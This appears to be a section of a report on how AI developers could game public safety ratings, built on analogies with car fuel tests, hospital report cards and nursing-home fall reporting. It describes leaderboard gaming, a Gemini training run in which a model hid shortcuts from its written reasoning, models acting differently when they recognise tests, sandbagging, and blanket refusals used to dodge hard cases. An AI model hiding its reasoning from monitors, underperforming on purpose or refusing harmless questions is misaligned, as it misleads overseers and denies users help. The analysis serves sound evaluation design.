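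Energy Star's limit on a refrigerator's energy use depends on the refrigerator's size, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker, so manufacturers can meet the limit partly by choosing a design that is allowed to use more energy. Similarly, if an AI rater set easier tests for "research previews", developers would soon label many more models that way.

### Tuning to the test

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption, but then the European Union and several governments began to base limits and taxes on it. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official laboratory figures with fuel and mileage records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers. Cars used more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. The gap was small and fairly stable for older cars, but averaged more than 50%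 for cars from 2014. At that rate, a car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 kilometres would burn over 7.5 on average. About 65% of the improvement in the laboratory figures since the policies began did not occur on the road.

Most of these people drove company cars and their employers paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other motorists. That could make the gap larger in every year, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

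Carmakers paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules were loose. According to media and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee cite, carmakers removed optional equipment and wing mirrors from the test car, taped over its seams and over-inflated its tyres. They could also tune an engine to the fixed series of speeds in the test.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers benefited from gaming even when the figures misled them. Gaming cost carmakers less than building better engines, and they passed on some of the saving in lower prices. The extra carbon dioxide harmed everyone else. Customers of a gamed AI model might have equally little reason to complain, since strangers would bear much of the risk. But the car buyers' gain depended on the legal limits. Without a limit, gaming only lets a seller charge more for a product that looks better than it is, and the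 same would be true of an AI rating not backed by law.

The AI version of this tactic is to train a model on the test or on very similar material. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how much a developer gains from training on those requests and votes. They trained versions of one model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena, then tested them on ArenaHard, whose results closely follow the leaderboard's. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

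Developers also get this material in very unequal amounts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in making the complaint. The training experiment is harder to dismiss because other developers can repeat it.

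Raters usually counter this with new, secret questions. These don't stay secret for long, because a developer that runs its own model online receives every request sent to it. The rater therefore has to keep writing new ones, which is expensive when the subject is cyberattacks or biological weapons and few people are qualified to write them. The old questions are still useful for comparison, because a model that does much better on them than on new ones of equal difficulty has probably learned the test, just as the gap between laboratory and road results exposed the carmakers.

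### Choosing what gets measured

In December 1990, New York started publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see warning signs that were missing from the data. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

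Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Is More Information Better?*, using national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. After report cards were introduced in the two states, their bypass patients became healthier as a group, compared with trends in other states, and the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, which made surgery appear safer on the report cards.

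The researchers then followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. The sicker patients did worse, and their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against a base rate of 9.4%. The report cards also had a benefit, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues judged the overall effect harmful. Their data covered at most the first four years, so hospitals may have improved later.

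One proposal is to grade hospitals on all patients with a given illness, instead of only those who have a given operation. This makes it harder to raise a rating by avoiding risky patients, because a surgeon can decline to operate but a hospital can hardly turn away someone having a heart attack. The rater then needs detailed records on many more patients.

A chatbot can avoid hard cases too, by refusing every question that mentions medicine, drugs or self-harm. It would then give no unsafe answers to those questions, but it also wouldn't help a frightened teenager who asked one. A rater can guard against this by counting refusals of harmless questions as failures, but the rater then needs a second set of prompts and has to justify which questions it considers harmless.

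### Sending the rater a special model

Developers can also choose which model the rater sees. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had favored. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that the unmodified model later ranked below months-old rivals on the same leaderboard.

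In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, the entry's name included the word "Experimental", and no rule specifically banned customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. A Meta executive denied manipulating the results. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a rival company, but his account isn't the only evidence that the two versions differed.

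Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to the launch, Singh and colleagues found. The organisers let developers test several variants at once and publish only the score they liked best. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because luck affects each result:

expected value of the highest of N scores > expected value of any one score

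Suppose the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the higher-scoring of two equally good variants will score 5.6 points above its true level, the highest of ten 15.4 points above, and the highest of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues checked the effect by entering one of Cohere's models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce that difference. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097.

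A colour threshold makes repeated attempts even more valuable. A model that is one standard error short of green has a 16% chance of passing a single test by luck. If the developer can try ten times and keep the best result, the chance is 82%.

Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Developers would lose some useful testing before launch. The organisers, who now call themselves Arena, replied that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release. Fresh votes remove the luck, but the developer still keeps what it learned from 27 trials about the style that voters like.

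A rater can avoid special versions by buying access through ordinary accounts without telling the developer. Common Sense Media comes close to this by using child and teenage accounts, and it notes in its reports any change a company makes to the product before the report is published. But it formally asks the company for information first, so the company knows that a test is coming. Anonymous purchases cost little for a chatbot on public sale. They don't work for a model that only vetted customers can use, and the developer might block a new account that sends a burst of attack prompts.

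### Leaving out the bad news

American nursing homes report their residents' falls to the government, which publishes the rates and uses some of them in its star ratings. The US health department's inspector general compared these reports with hospital bills in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). The inspector general identified 42,236 falls that had put residents in hospital with major injuries in the year to June 2023, and the homes had not reported 18,369 of them.

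Homes with the lowest published fall rates, up to 2%, had left out almost two thirds of these falls, while homes with rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. Leaving out falls lowers the published rate, which explains part of this difference. Still, a family that chooses a home for its low rate may be choosing one that keeps poor records. One large home in New York had reported three of 13 such falls and had five stars overall.

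The inspectors didn't establish why homes left out falls, so the 43% may include honest mistakes. In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) looked for inflated reporting by comparing the ratings of 1,219 Californian homes with financial records and patients' complaints. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* reports that they concluded at least 6% of homes inflated their figures. According to Brookings' *Five star ratings for sub par service*, self-reported measures could lift a home with three stars for its inspection to five overall.

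Checking reports against somebody else's records, such as existing hospital bills, is a strong countermeasure. But HHS OIG warned that changing the official measure could take years, and it still lists both of its recommendations as open.

AI raters have no record of harm as good as hospital bills. Someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice may never tell a doctor where the advice came from, and the developer holds the record of the conversation. Raters can use court filings and government incident reports, but these cover only a small part of the harm.

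Giving a red grade by default for missing evidence works only when the rater knows that something is missing, such as a safety report for a new model. It wouldn't have caught the nursing homes, whose forms looked complete because a fall that nobody entered looked the same as no fall. For incidents, the rater could ask a senior manager at the developer to sign a statement that its list of incidents is complete, and give a critical score if the statement turns out to be false.

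### Better policies, same conduct

A company can improve its documents without changing what it does. The Future of Life Institute's experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonably good, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts public criticism. They also found that xAI's safety framework had no procedure linking breaches of its risk thresholds to release decisions. The institute summarized the companies' frameworks as having "weak teeth".

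Developers that improve their documents without lowering the risk aren't always gaming the rating. Legal deadlines prompted some of these documents, and a company may write a policy before it has had a chance to follow it. But the effect on a rating can be large. Under the seafood formula, an online model that scores 3 on all four criteria is yellow. If better documents raise its risk management score from 3 to 4, its final score rises to (3 × 3 × 4 × 3)^(1/4) = 3.22 and it turns green, even though the model hasn't changed.

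The rater could give a company no more than 3 for documents alone. To score higher, the company would have to show that it had followed its policy when that meant giving something up, for instance by delaying a release after a bad test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The rater would need inside access to check such evidence, and a well-run company that has never faced a crisis might have little to show.

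### Gaming that nobody intended

A model can learn to game a measure without anyone at the company intending it. In October 2026, Google described a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Google reports that shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

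Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A public rater should be careful about rewarding clean-looking reasoning for the same reason. If it earned a better colour, developers would have a motive to train for it, and would lose one of their better ways of noticing bad behaviour.

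Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, the problem that Tse and colleagues raised. Testing through anonymous accounts helps only if the requests also look ordinary. Realistic tests take longer to build and run, and the rater can never be sure they are realistic enough.

### Public rules and secret questions

Whether a developer games a rating depends partly on what happens if the rater finds out. Let R be the cost of real improvement, G the cost of gaming, p the chance that the rater catches it, and L what the developer then loses. Gaming is cheaper if:

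G + p × L < R

Suppose a developer could earn a green rating by spending $12 million on better safeguards or $2 million on tuning its model to the test. If getting caught would cost it another $20 million, the rater has to catch more than half of such cases to make the safeguards cheaper on average. If getting caught would cost another $40 million, catching more than a quarter is enough. A rater with a small budget might therefore do better with a few thorough surprise checks, and a long-lasting red grade for developers caught cheating, than with a light check of every model. But it would need strong evidence before accusing anyone.

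Developers can fairly object to secret tests because they can't check a test they haven't seen. The questions may be ambiguous, or the software that judges the answers may be wrong, and a developer with a bad grade has more reason than anyone to look for the error. Google, for example, complained that a test of Gemini seemed to use features closed to under-18s, and outsiders can't settle that claim without seeing the test.

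To improve their models, developers need to know the criteria, the thresholds and the scoring rules, but they don't need the questions in advance. Similarly, a restaurant can know the deduction for every fault without knowing when the inspector will come. The rater could keep the live questions secret, publish each set after retiring it, and show a developer its model's failed answers before publishing the grade. The developer of an online model already has those exchanges in its records. An independent referee could see everything and settle disputes. The main drawback is that the rater has to replace the questions after each round.

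A critical score needs particular care because a single test can decide the whole rating, which gives developers a strong reason to game that test and makes an error on it serious. If a rater ran 20 critical tests and each had an independent 1% chance of failing a safe model, about 18% of safe models would be rated red by mistake. Retests would catch most of these errors, but the rater has to set the number of retests in advance and apply it to every developer. Otherwise a developer could keep retesting a dangerous model until it passed by chance.

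Regularly raising the thresholds does little to counter false scores. If only 35% of the measured improvement is real, as with European cars, raising a threshold by three points produces about one point of real improvement.

### The criteria that are hardest to game

| Criterion | How a developer could game it | Evidence that is hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and reversibility of release | Describe a broad release as a limited one | Whether a stranger can buy or download the model |
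| Serious misuse with safeguards on | Train the safeguards on known attacks, or make the model look less capable in tests | A successful attack by outside testers on the version customers get |
| Harm in ordinary use | Tune the model to the prompts, or refuse all hard cases | Repeated tests from ordinary accounts, and court or medical records |
| The developer's risk management | Publish better documents | Delayed releases, outside audits and the treatment of staff who complain |

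Reach is the hardest criterion for developers to game, since anyone can check whether a model's weights are on the internet. But a rating can't rely on reach alone, because wide reach adds a lot of risk if a model is dangerous and hardly any if it is weak.

Misuse probably matters most, and a red grade for it is more trustworthy than a green one. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's hardest network, that proved it had the ability. A failed attack proves much less, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the developer may have prepared for that particular attack. A green grade for misuse should therefore have an early expiry date.

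Risk management is the easiest part of the rating for developers to game, but the rater can't leave it out, because nobody can test for stolen weights or careless internal use by buying access to a model.
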